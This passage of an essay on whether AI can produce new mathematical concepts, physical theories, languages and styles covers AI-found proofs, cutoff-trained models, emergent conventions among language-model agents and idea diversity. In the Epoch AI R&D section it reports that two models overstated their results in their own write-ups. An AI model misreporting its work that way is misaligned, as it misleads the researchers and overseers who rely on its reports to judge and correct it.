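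It is harder to say whether the proof introduces a new concept. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* quotes Tao as saying in March that a proof would need either "a new type of mathematics" or a connection between areas that nobody had linked. Early reactions point both ways. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* (2026) quotes Jonathan Keating of the University of Oxford, who said that the October proof of the weaker statement used many things people had "toyed with" but never put together. The full proof seemed to him to have "completely different ingredients".

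Tao's first impression was that the proof draws on the full power of recent work in arithmetic geometry and the Langlands programme, a large body of theory that links number theory with the study of symmetry. James Maynard, also at Oxford, said it was too early to tell how much of the proof was conceptual and how much used existing techniques. These impressions are compatible, because a proof can connect existing work in a new way. A new connection alone might have been enough by the account Tao gave in March.

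### Exotic spheres

Topologists count two shapes as the same if one can be stretched into the other without tearing or gluing. A stricter test also requires the stretching to be smooth, with no creases or corners. An exotic sphere is the same as an ordinary sphere by the first test but not by the stricter one. MeteoWeb's *OpenAI scuote la matematica* (2026) recounts that John Milnor found a seven-dimensional exotic sphere in 1956, and that the four-dimensional sphere became the last great open case. The smooth Poincaré conjecture in four dimensions was that this sphere has no exotic version.

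OpenAI's model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture with a computer-checked proof that an exotic four-dimensional sphere exists. To show that a shape is exotic, a mathematician finds a quantity that any two smoothly equivalent shapes must share, and shows that it differs between the new shape and the ordinary sphere. The model found two ways to do this, one using a calculation that Mikhail Khovanov invented in the 1990s and the other based on counting solutions to equations that originated in physics. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 声称攻克四维光滑庞加莱猜想，六篇论文 465 页数学证明仍待独立验证*, the computer-checked proof, written in Lean, uses the second method and shows only that an exotic sphere exists. The papers also argue that there are infinitely many exotic spheres, but no computer has checked that part.

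Ciprian Manolescu of Stanford University told *Nature* that the proof contains new ideas and builds partly on his own work, according to 72news.ru's *OpenAI заявила об опровержении гипотезы Пуанкаре* (2026). The model therefore did more than repeat known arguments. But it was searching for a kind of object that Milnor had introduced seventy years earlier, and Gangloff distinguishes searching for a specified kind of object from arriving at a new kind.

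### Who contributed what

| Contribution | Navier–Stokes with a force | Riemann hypothesis | Exotic spheres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the problem | The Clay Institute, then OpenAI's staff | Riemann, then Anthropic's staff | Topologists, decades ago |
| Supplied the method | People suggested using a force, and agents found the vortex | Alpöge chose the approach, and Claude supplied many later steps | The model, using tools that people had invented |
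| Introduced a new concept | None reported | Possibly Claude or Alpöge | New ideas, but no new kind of object reported |
| Judged the result worth having | Mathematicians, long before the proof | Mathematicians, long before the proof | Mathematicians, long before the proof |

The last row shows the clearest remaining division of labour between people and AI. Mathematicians had decided which statements mattered before any agent began work. Lean can check whether a proof is correct but not whether the result is important, so it would accept a proof that 2 + 2 = 4 as well as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

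OpenAI's October release followed the same pattern on a larger scale. Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the model received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, and solved or made progress on 372 (about 9%). Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. The model needed no day-by-day guidance for most of these results, but somebody else had written the questions.

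This doesn't show that AI can't choose a good question, because nobody asked it to. Older programs already proposed their own conjectures. *Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?* (Shalyt, Regev and colleagues, 2026) mentions Graffiti, which generated conjectures about networks, and the Ramanujan Machine, which generated formulas for constants such as π. It is harder to tell which of many possible questions are worth years of work.

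### What a solved problem stands for

On 11 September, three days after OpenAI's announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published a joint statement. Tao (2026), a signatory, posted it on his blog in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. The statement accepts that language models can now solve major open problems, but calls solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding and insight. As Rzeczpospolita's *Najtęższe umysły świata* summarises the reasoning, mathematicians value a great unsolved problem mainly because trying to solve it leads them to develop new concepts and methods.

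Introducing negative numbers is a simple example of what mathematicians call theory building. Before anyone had the concept, nobody could take three from two. The concept made that subtraction possible, along with a whole class of other calculations.

If the medallists are right, the number of problems AI has solved is a poor measure of how many new ideas it has had. The measure works better for people, because a person who proves a great theorem has usually had to understand something new to do it. A system that can try far more combinations may reach the same theorem without a general insight.

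But the statement is about what mathematics is for and doesn't show that AI proofs lack concepts. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who helped verify the Riemann proof, said mathematicians know it is correct but "don't know what the proof is". Those 17 million lines could contain a concept that nobody has recognised.

Something like this seems to have happened earlier in 2026, when Anthropic's model Fable found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim about when an algebraic transformation can be undone by another of the same kind. Shalyt and colleagues say that the construction was hard to understand at first, and that later work generalised it and restated it in geometric terms that people could follow. The general idea thus came from both the machine's example and the later efforts to explain it, so it would be arbitrary to give either all the credit.

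Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, argued in one of Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) that what counts as mathematical understanding has changed before. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, for example, fills thousands of pages written over decades, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb. He expects that groups of mathematicians may have to interpret AI proofs too.

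The comparison is partly fair, but each part of the classification had an author who understood it when writing it. *Century-old maths riddle on prime numbers 'solved' with AI, claims Anthropic mathematician* (2026) reports that the number theorist Brian Conrad criticised Alpöge for releasing a proof that its own author did not fully understand. Checking the proof can't show whether Claude understood it.

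### New solutions, new laws and new frameworks

Physics offers a sharper way to ask what is missing. In July 2026 Shalyt and colleagues sorted discoveries into three classes and looked for examples by people and by AI:

| Class of discovery | By people | By AI |
|---|---|---|
| New solution or capability | Transistors | Predicting the weather and how proteins fold |
| New equation or law | Kepler's laws of planetary motion | A formula for the concentration of dark matter |
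| New mathematical framework or principle | Calculus, field theory | ? |

The question mark is theirs. They wrote that no AI had yet successfully used a new principle or invented a new mathematical framework. They don't treat the classes as strictly separate. For instance, general relativity was a new framework, and Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of the space around a star was only a solution of its equations, but that solution led physicists to black holes.

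Shalyt and colleagues also describe AI as developing in the opposite direction from human physics. Physics moved from prediction, as in Mayan astronomy, to formulas such as Kepler's, and then to general principles such as Newton's. Early AI programs searched for explicit formulas, but the best-known recent ones, such as the protein model AlphaFold, predict accurately without producing any law. The paper attributes this shift to developers' incentives, which makes it a choice they could reverse.

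The paper doesn't attribute the empty box to a lack of creativity either. It argues that new ideas are easy to generate in a large enough search space, and that the difficult part is estimating which one will be worth the effort. That effort can take years, as Einstein's decade of work on relativity did. Great physicists seem to have a feeling for which ideas are worth pursuing, but they rarely write it down, so models have little to learn it from. Training also favours answers that most experts would accept, while a revolutionary idea looks wrong to most experts at first.

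These are plausible reasons for the gap, and each could change. Developers could reward a system for defending an unpopular hypothesis through a long series of tests, or train it in simulated worlds without giving it their laws. Shalyt and colleagues also propose a program that adopts temporary axioms, works out their consequences and revises the axioms when a contradiction appears. Lean does not do this, because it checks what follows from axioms but does not revise them.

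The results since July don't clearly include a new theory by AI. The vortex for which the Navier–Stokes equations break down is a new solution of existing equations, like Schwarzschild's solution of Einstein's equations. The exotic spheres are new examples of a known kind. None of the results proposes a new principle of nature, so there is still no example in physics.

If the scheme also covers mathematics, as it does in Shalyt and colleagues' extension, the Riemann proof is the best candidate. In their extension, individual formulas for π are solutions, the theory of continued fractions that covers many of them is a law, and a recent theory that unifies them is a framework. If mathematicians find that long chains of theta lifts let them treat whole numbers much as Stepanov treated polynomials, and use the technique on other problems, they might well call the technique a framework, but they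 probably won't if it works only for this proof.

That judgement could take years. Patel points out in *Terence Tao* that Copernicus's model, which had the planets circling the sun, at first made less accurate predictions than Ptolemy's older model, which had the earth at the centre. Someone judging the two by their errors alone would have kept the wrong theory. An empty box in December 2026 is therefore weak evidence of a difference in kind, since a framework may already exist whose value nobody has recognised.

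### Models trained only on old text

Researchers can test AI on an already accepted theory instead of waiting to see whether a new one gains acceptance. In a cutoff test, they train a model only on text from before a discovery and see whether it can make the discovery. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed the best-known version, which would test whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

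The cutoff year affects what such a test would show. In 1907, Einstein published the idea that gravity and acceleration have the same local effects, so a model with a 1911 cutoff might have read the very principle that, according to the argument about Einstein's jump, a language model can't reach. The model would still have to develop the theory, but testing the jump itself would require an earlier cutoff or removing that idea from the training text.

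Michael Hla attempted something similar in a project called Machina Mirabilis, whose models he publishes under the name mhla. *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* describes a model with 3.29 billion weights that Hla trained on old text and then on more physics, and finally rewarded for reasoning about observations that contradict nineteenth-century theory.

One of these observations is the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. If light is simply a wave, brighter light should give each electron more energy. In fact, brighter light only releases more electrons, and the energy of the fastest ones depends on the light's frequency:

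maximum energy = hν − W

Here h is Planck's constant, ν is now the frequency of the light, and W is the energy an electron needs to escape. Einstein explained the effect in 1905 by supposing that light delivers its energy in packets of size hν. The model has to work out why its own physics doesn't explain the effect.

Hla reports that the model scored 0.58 on the physics evaluation and that a later version did better. The score is hard to interpret as a rate of discovery because the exercise was easier than the one Einstein faced. Hla chose observations that physicists now know to be decisive, while a physicist in 1900 had to pick them out from everything else that theory left unexplained. Training also taught the model to look for failures in its physics.

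Some of the models had also seen later text. According to mhla's *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, the standard starting model, trained on 22 billion tokens, "includes some post-1900 data". The model that scored 0.58 appears to derive from it. Hla trained a separate series on pre-1900 text alone to avoid the problem. Another version, described in mhla's *GPT-1905*, has a later cutoff that includes Planck's early work and Hendrik Lorentz's theory of electrons but not special relativity. Lorentz had already worked out much of the mathematics that special relativity uses, so that version would have less left to discover to reach that theory.

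A larger model, talkie, has 13 billion weights and a cutoff at the end of 1930, chosen because works published by then are free of copyright in the United States. Relativity was already well known by that date, so talkie can't be tested on it. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, suggest testing it on later inventions instead, such as Igor Sikorsky's helicopter patent of 1935 or Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers.

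Talkie's most interesting success so far is that it can sometimes write a new Python program from a few examples, even though Python was created decades after the model's training cutoff. Given a function that encodes a message by moving every letter five places forward in the alphabet, it wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus. This one-character change suggests an understanding of inverses. But all its correct programs were either one line long or slight changes to an example.

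Even here, Levine and colleagues could not entirely exclude later information. The model contains some information about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War, probably because of misdated documents or modern introductions to old books. The researchers also used current Claude models to judge its answers and hold practice conversations with it, which introduced modern habits.

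### Why failure is hard to interpret

If talkie failed to invent the Turing machine, it would be hard to say why. It might lack an ability that no language model can have, it might be too small, or its training data might be poor, since software has to read the old pages from scans. Levine and colleagues found that, with the same amount of computing, training on ordinary machine transcriptions achieved only 30% of the performance of training on human transcriptions. Simple cleaning raised this to 70%.

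Researchers could train a second model of the same size on the same old text plus a clear explanation of the discovery, then ask it to use the theory on unfamiliar problems. If the second model also failed, they could learn nothing about invention from the first model's failure to invent the theory. Levine and colleagues already compare talkie with a twin trained on the modern web. The twin does better on average even on questions that would have made sense in 1930, so the old text itself lowers talkie's performance.

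A bigger model will help only up to a point, because the supply of old writing is limited. Levine and colleagues estimate that they can collect well over a trillion tokens from before 1931, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. Such a model would be far weaker than the systems that solved the problems of 2026, and a cutoff of 1911 would leave even less text. A failure by a model of this size would therefore barely support the claim that AI can't make such discoveries at all, though a success would refute it if the model had certainly seen nothing written after the cutoff.

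In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked much stronger models to invent an AI training method as good as one that human researchers had developed too recently for the models to have seen it. The models could run experiments costing thousands of dollars. The method from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced 15% of the improvement that the human method did, and the one from Claude Fable 5 produced 2%.

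These failures are much more informative than a failure by talkie, because size and old scans can't explain them. One likely reason they contrast with the mathematical results is that a computer can check each step of an agent's proof, while testing a new training method takes expensive experiments whose results may depend partly on luck. Both models also overstated their results in their write-ups, which suggests that they were poor judges of their own ideas. Shalyt and colleagues consider this weakness the most important.

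Two newer models did better but did not fully match the human method. They had already been exposed to that method, so their results are weak evidence of whether they can invent. The model behind the Navier–Stokes proof was much stronger than GPT-5.6 Sol and was not tested. To test whether stronger models can invent, Epoch would need a new human discovery each time, one made after the model's training ended and inaccessible to it during the test.

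## New languages, styles and conventions

A language or a style of music often grows out of what many people do, even if none of them planned it, whereas a theorem usually has an author. To compare people with AI here, we have to look at groups as well as individuals.

### A language that children made

The best human example is Nicaraguan Sign Language. Before the 1970s most deaf Nicaraguans stayed at home and rarely met one another. Many used home signs, gestures that a deaf person and their family work out for themselves. Then a special school opened in the capital, Managua. It had 25 deaf pupils in 1974 and 251 by 1983, according to *The organization of verb meaning in Lengua de Señas Nicaragüense (LSN)*. The teachers had little success using Spanish, but the pupils began signing to each other. *Convergence and Emergence* (Coppola, Flaherty and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 1,600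 signers, aged 4 to 65.

New pupils learned from older ones every year, and people tend to keep the signing they learned as children. Researchers can therefore reconstruct the language's history by comparing signers of different ages. In *Children creating core properties of language*, Senghas, Kita and Özyürek (2004) asked 30 deaf signers from three successive age groups to retell a cartoon, and compared their signs with the gestures 10 hearing people made while telling it in Spanish. They looked at events such as rolling down a hill, which has a manner (rolling) and a path (down). The two happen together, but spoken languages usually express them in separate words.

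In *From Seed to System*, Kocab, Senghas and Pyers (2022) studied how signers use their faces and bodies to mark questions such as "who?" and "where?" They counted six movements, including the furrowed brow, among 34 signers and 16 hearing people. The table combines the two studies.

| Group | Manner and path in one movement | Manner and path in sequence | Brow furrows per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
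| Hearing Spanish speakers | 100% | 0% | 11 |
| First signers (joined before 1984) | 73% | 27% | 26 |
| Second group (from 1984) | 32% | 78% | 60 |
| Third group (from 1993) | 38% | 73% | 85 |

The percentages can add up to more than 100 because one expression can do both. The hearing people's gestures never put manner and path in sequence. The first signers sometimes did, and the children who learned from them made it their usual practice.

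Splitting an event in two loses some information, since "roll" followed by "descend" could mean two separate events. Some signers in all three groups avoided this by repeating the first sign, as in "roll descend roll". That phrase can go inside another pair of signs, so the pattern can produce ever longer expressions, like the rule that puts "Mary said that" in front of any sentence. But the change from gesture to language was probably more gradual than the table suggests. An abstract in the Language Evolution and Computation Bibliography reports that a reanalysis of the original data found an intermediate form, mainly in the earliest signing, that combined one movement showing both manner and path with a separate sign for manner or path.

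The children also did not simply copy the most common gesture around them, since the brow furrow became their main marker even though hearing people tilted their heads about three times as often as they furrowed their brows when asking questions. Kocab and colleagues found that the choice was not explained by how long people held each movement or by whether it coincided with the question word. Consistent with this, laboratory studies by the psychologist Elissa Newport and others show that children who learn from inconsistent speech produce a more systematic language than the one they heard.

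Coppola and colleagues distinguish emergence from convergence. In emergence, a new form or rule appears, often because a learner gives an old form a new function. In convergence, a group settles on fewer forms, mostly because its members communicate with one another. The first signers' hearing children learned from the same people as the second group of deaf pupils, but they rarely signed with others their own age. Their signing converged less than the pupils' did.

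The movements in Nicaraguan Sign Language resemble the gestures of hearing Nicaraguans, so in a broad sense the deaf children who created it recombined what they had seen. But the rule for taking a movement apart and putting the pieces in order was not in those gestures. People who doubt that AI can create new forms can reasonably ask for a comparable example, but they can't require that its author intended the result, because the children were presumably trying to talk to each other, not to design a grammar.

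### Conventions among language models

Groups of language models can converge on a convention without anyone choosing it for them. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025) adapted a naming game that researchers had already tried with people. At each step, a program paired two of 24 agents at random and showed each the same ten letters in a shuffled order. Each agent named a letter, and both gained points if the letters matched and lost points if they didn't. An agent saw only its own last five rounds, and its prompt did not mention that it belonged to a group.

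Two agents choosing at random will match one time in ten. By round 15, groups built on three of the four models tested had settled on a single letter. Groups built on the least advanced model, Llama-2-70b-Chat, took longer. Groups of 200 agents also reached agreement, as did groups choosing from all 26 letters.

Groups developed a bias toward some letters, even when agents tested alone had shown no preference between them. Ashery and colleagues traced this bias in games with only two letters. In one case, an agent that had said M to a partner who said Q, and then Q to a partner who said M, chose M next about 85% of the time. With the two letters swapped throughout, an agent chose Q only 45% of the time. Small imbalances like this made one letter succeed more often, which led agents to repeat it.

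The researchers then added agents that always used the other letter. Once there were enough of them, the whole group switched. It took more of these agents to overturn a letter the group favoured than one it did not.

These are real conventions, and the evidence that they came from the agents is stronger than it is for Moltbook's religion, which a person may have started. But the researchers supplied the letters and rewarded agents for matching. In Coppola's terms, the experiment produced convergence without emergence. It also could not have shown a first grammar appearing, because that would require learners with no prior exposure to language, and these models had already learned human languages.

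### Loops that feed on their own output

If the agents in a loop have no reason to agree and nobody selects among their outputs, variety can disappear without anything useful replacing it. In *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025) connected two models. One generated a picture from a description, and the other described the picture in at most 50 words. The new description then went back to the first model. They ran 100 deliberately varied starting descriptions at each of seven temperatures, for a total of 700 loops of 100 rounds each.

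One loop began with a prime minister studying plans for a peace deal. It moved on to people reading in a library, then to a grand library with no people in it, and ended with a luxurious red room. Other loops ended with stormy lighthouses, gothic cathedrals or city streets at night. The researchers call the results "visual elevator music". A higher temperature made each step more varied, but the loops still ended with much the same scenes. Fifteen other pairings of models also drifted towards stock scenes. In a similar loop described in *Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models* (2026), successive pictures were very alike from the second round.

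Hintze and colleagues sorted the final descriptions into 12 themes, but that number is approximate. The sorting method produces however many groups a researcher requests, and a rule of thumb gave 12. When the same rule was applied to the descriptions from one temperature at a time, it mostly gave 15 to 20, even though a subset can't really contain more themes than the full set. Some of the 12 themes are also very broad, such as landscapes and animals.

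The loops are also weaker evidence about creativity than the researchers suggest. The second model had instructions to describe each picture, not to improve it or make something new, and neither model could reject a dull result. Stories also drift when people retell them. In the 1930s the psychologist Frederic Bartlett had people retell a story from memory, each working from the last person's version, and the story moved towards what they already found familiar.

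A related worry concerns training. In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* that models trained on the output of earlier models gradually lose the rare parts of the original data, which they called model collapse. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found the same year that this depends largely on discarding the old data. In a simple statistical model, they compared two ways of training a series of n models. If each model learns only from the previous one's output, the error grows in proportion to n. If each learns from the original data and everything produced since, the error is proportional to this sum:

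1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

After ten rounds, the error is ten times its starting value in the first case and about 1.55 times in the second. In the second case, it cannot exceed about 1.64 times, however many rounds follow. Collapse is therefore a risk of the first way of training, not an inevitable result of training models on model output.

The deaf children in Managua also learned from the output of earlier learners, and their language gained structure. It lost some variety, since a few question markers came to dominate. But the children used it to tell each other things, so a sign that nobody understood was of little use, whereas nothing in the picture loop could fail because nobody understood it.

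### One good idea and many different ones

Studies of AI creativity seem to contradict one another partly because some score single ideas and others score how much a set of ideas varies. Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, did both. They compared students' and GPT-4's ideas for new products costing under $50 by asking potential customers how likely they were to buy each one. GPT-4's ideas scored higher on average and were seven times as likely to rank in the top 10% of the combined set. Having AI rewrite the students' ideas made no meaningful difference to customers' interest, so better writing didn't explain the result. People rated GPT-4's ideas as only slightly less novel than the students'.

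People did worse still on a test that scores strangeness. *AlienBench* (Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen, 2026) uses a task that the psychologist Thomas Ward introduced in 1994, in which people imagine a creature from another planet. Ward found that even professional science-fiction writers mostly kept the basic features of animals on Earth. AlienBench checks ten such features and gives a point for each one that differs in kind. A creature with six legs gets no point for movement because it still walks, but one that rolls gets a point. Given the same short prompt, 100 people averaged 1.93 points, and the ten models' averages ranged from 2.16 to 6.88.

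A feature that the writer didn't mention scored zero, so longer descriptions had an advantage. The people were online workers who typically spent about 11 minutes on the task and had little reason to write more. The models had probably been trained on a lot of science fiction, and the score doesn't distinguish a remembered alien from a new one. When the prompt asked for a creature as different from Earth's as possible, every model scored at least 8.68, but the researchers did not give people that prompt. The result still counts against the claim that models always stay closer to the familiar than people do. The score doesn't measure variety, so a model could do well by describing the same creature thirty times.

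Variety is where models do worse. Terwiesch and colleagues found that GPT-4's product ideas resembled one another more than the students' ideas did, and they found the same pattern in data from three earlier studies. To see why this matters, suppose a source draws at random from k equally likely ideas. After n draws, the expected number of different ideas is:

k × (1 − (1 − 1/k)ⁿ)

A source with 50 ideas will give about 43 different ones in 100 random draws, and a source with 1,000 will give about 95. After 1,000 draws, the first will have given all 50 of its ideas and the second about 632. The first source may be enough for a company that needs one good product, but a culture that relied on it would soon be repeating the same ideas.

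GPT-4 did not run out of ideas so quickly. As the number of its ideas rose from 100 to 1,000, they covered more of the range and came close to what people covered, though they rarely reached some areas. Newer models gave more varied ideas than older ones. Combining models from different companies and assigning the model different personas also increased variety.

Combining models may help less in future, however. Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, gave open-ended prompts to 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. A program turned each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and the researchers measured the distance between answers from different companies' models:

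distance = 1 − cosine of the angle between the two lists

Two answers with the same meaning would have a distance near 0. When the models listed unusual uses for everyday objects, the average distance fell from about 0.50 for the earliest models to below 0.40 for the latest. For 100 prompts taken from real conversations, it fell only from about 0.34 to 0.32. This is compatible with the finding that newer models are more varied, because that study compared answers from the same model, while this one compared answers from different companies' models. Each model can give a wider range of answers than before while competing models give nearly the same range.

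Patel and colleagues collected only one answer from each model per prompt and had no human comparison. Part of the fall might also reflect changes in length or layout. Hintze and colleagues found that they could not meaningfully compare such distances between short and long texts.

Lower variety would matter little if the missing ideas were bad. In *Good human thinking populates AI's semantic blind spots*, Moon, Johnson and colleagues (2026) tested whether they were, using college admissions essays, uses for everyday objects and solutions to a problem between people. They scored each human answer by its distance from the usual clusters of AI answers. Most suggested uses for a brick involve building or weighing something down, so grinding it up to make dye would score highly.

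Answers further from the AI clusters did better on five of nine measures of quality or achievement and about the same on the other four. The clearest link was with creativity, where essays one standard deviation further from the clusters were rated about a third of a standard deviation more creative. The links with the applicants' test scores and college grades were much weaker and may only mean that strong students write less typical essays.

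People also gave kinds of answers that a pool of 66 models did not. Unusual AI answers were hardly more likely to receive high creativity scores, and were slightly less likely to when the task was to think of uses for objects. Pushing a model away from its usual answers may therefore produce odd ideas more easily than good ones.

### One model against many people

Some of the difference in variety may come from comparing an individual with a crowd. Asking one model for 100 ideas is rather like asking one person 100 times, without the range of backgrounds that 100 people would have. Using a pool of 66 models partly addresses this objection, but those models had learned from overlapping text, and each gave only ten uses for a brick.

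Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2026) tried to build a more varied crowd in *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness*. They recreated Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures from about 2008 to 2016. A user saw 15 pictures drawn by small neural networks, picked one or more as parents, and received a new set with random changes. After several rounds, the user could publish a picture for others to develop further. In the new version, the researchers replaced the users with an AI model that could see the pictures, and ran 2,000 sessions of 20 rounds each.

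The researchers measured variety by choosing 100 representative pictures and calculating how large the circles around them had to be to cover the whole collection. They did this for the pictures' appearance and again for captions describing their subjects. Larger circles mean more variety.

| Who chose the pictures | Variety of appearance | Variety of subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.612 | 0.692 |
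| One model | 0.614 | 0.696 |
| One model with 10 personas | 0.605 | 0.698 |
| One model with 1,000 personas | 0.665 | 0.734 |
| People | 0.681 | 0.730 |

Using ten personas didn't increase variety. One was told to look for the dry red of terracotta and filled part of the collection with nearly identical red squares. With 1,000 personas, each usually had to start from pictures that others had made, and variety rose to roughly the human level.

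The scores overstate this success. Between 10% and 20% of the pictures in the largest group's collection were busy patterns that people couldn't recognize as anything, but their captions described a variety of subjects. Random choice also scored about as well as the single model, so variety alone can't identify a good collection. The human pictures still looked sharper to the researchers, and people made bolder changes, with one line of descent going from a face to an eye, a frog and then a car.

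A thousand personas also all run on one model. Each session began with a fresh copy, so no agent developed a taste over months. Giving an agent more memory within a session did not reliably help. Agents that could see their last ten steps produced many almost photographic images of soda cans from above.

Most people never start a new style. If one musician in 10,000 does, a study of 100 musicians has about a 1% chance of including one, so none of these studies could show that people in general do something that AI can't. They also didn't test for what Boden called transformational creativity, since an invented alien or a new use for a brick can be original without giving anyone else a new way of working.

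### What an audience adds

A new way of painting becomes a style only when other people take it up. An audience keeps some attempts and forgets the rest, which allows rare successes to accumulate. Suppose one new picture in 100 is worth keeping. A Picbreeder session of 20 rounds shows about 300 pictures, so there is about a 95% chance that at least one is worth keeping. A user who notices it can publish it, and somebody else can start from it. A loop that passes on one picture at random would usually lose it.

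The Managua signers did something similar without meaning to judge anything. Hearing people and the first signers made several different movements when asking questions, and later children took up some more than others. Because the children then signed with one another, the movements they favored became part of the language.

AI models can act as an audience, but so far their preferences have been fairly uniform. In the Picbreeder experiment, the model always had a clear favourite and kept returning to the same pictures, even when the researchers added random choices. Human users' tastes varied more. One regular user preferred plain shapes and straight lines, while others looked for insects or faces, so several families of pictures could develop side by side.

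The unreadable patterns pose a harder problem, because the model's personas kept choosing them even though they mean nothing to people. Earle and colleagues suspect that the patterns exploit errors in the model's vision, and suggest testing this by having it caption the same picture repeatedly. If the captions kept changing, the model would probably not be seeing anything definite in the picture. If they stayed the same, the patterns would be harder to dismiss as errors, though even a consistent machine taste might not interest people.

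A population of varied agents that learn from one another would be a better comparison with human culture than a single chatbot. The agents would need different training and experiences, and either lasting memories or changing weights. Newcomers would have to learn from older members, and all of them would need a reason to communicate and the freedom to ignore what they didn't find useful. Each experiment described here includes some of these features, but none includes them all. Developers could add all of them, and variety already rises when researchers add personas or combine models, so the present gap between AI and human culture looks like a matter of degree and design.

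Researchers could test the Nicaraguan case more directly with networks that had never learned a language. They would show the first networks videos of people's gestures, have them describe events to one another, and then train new networks on the signals the first ones produced. If later generations split "rolling down" into two signs that they could reuse in new combinations, machines would have made a grammatical rule that was missing from their input. If they never did, researchers would still need to find out whether the networks lacked something that children have, or were only too few, too similar or in contact too briefly.
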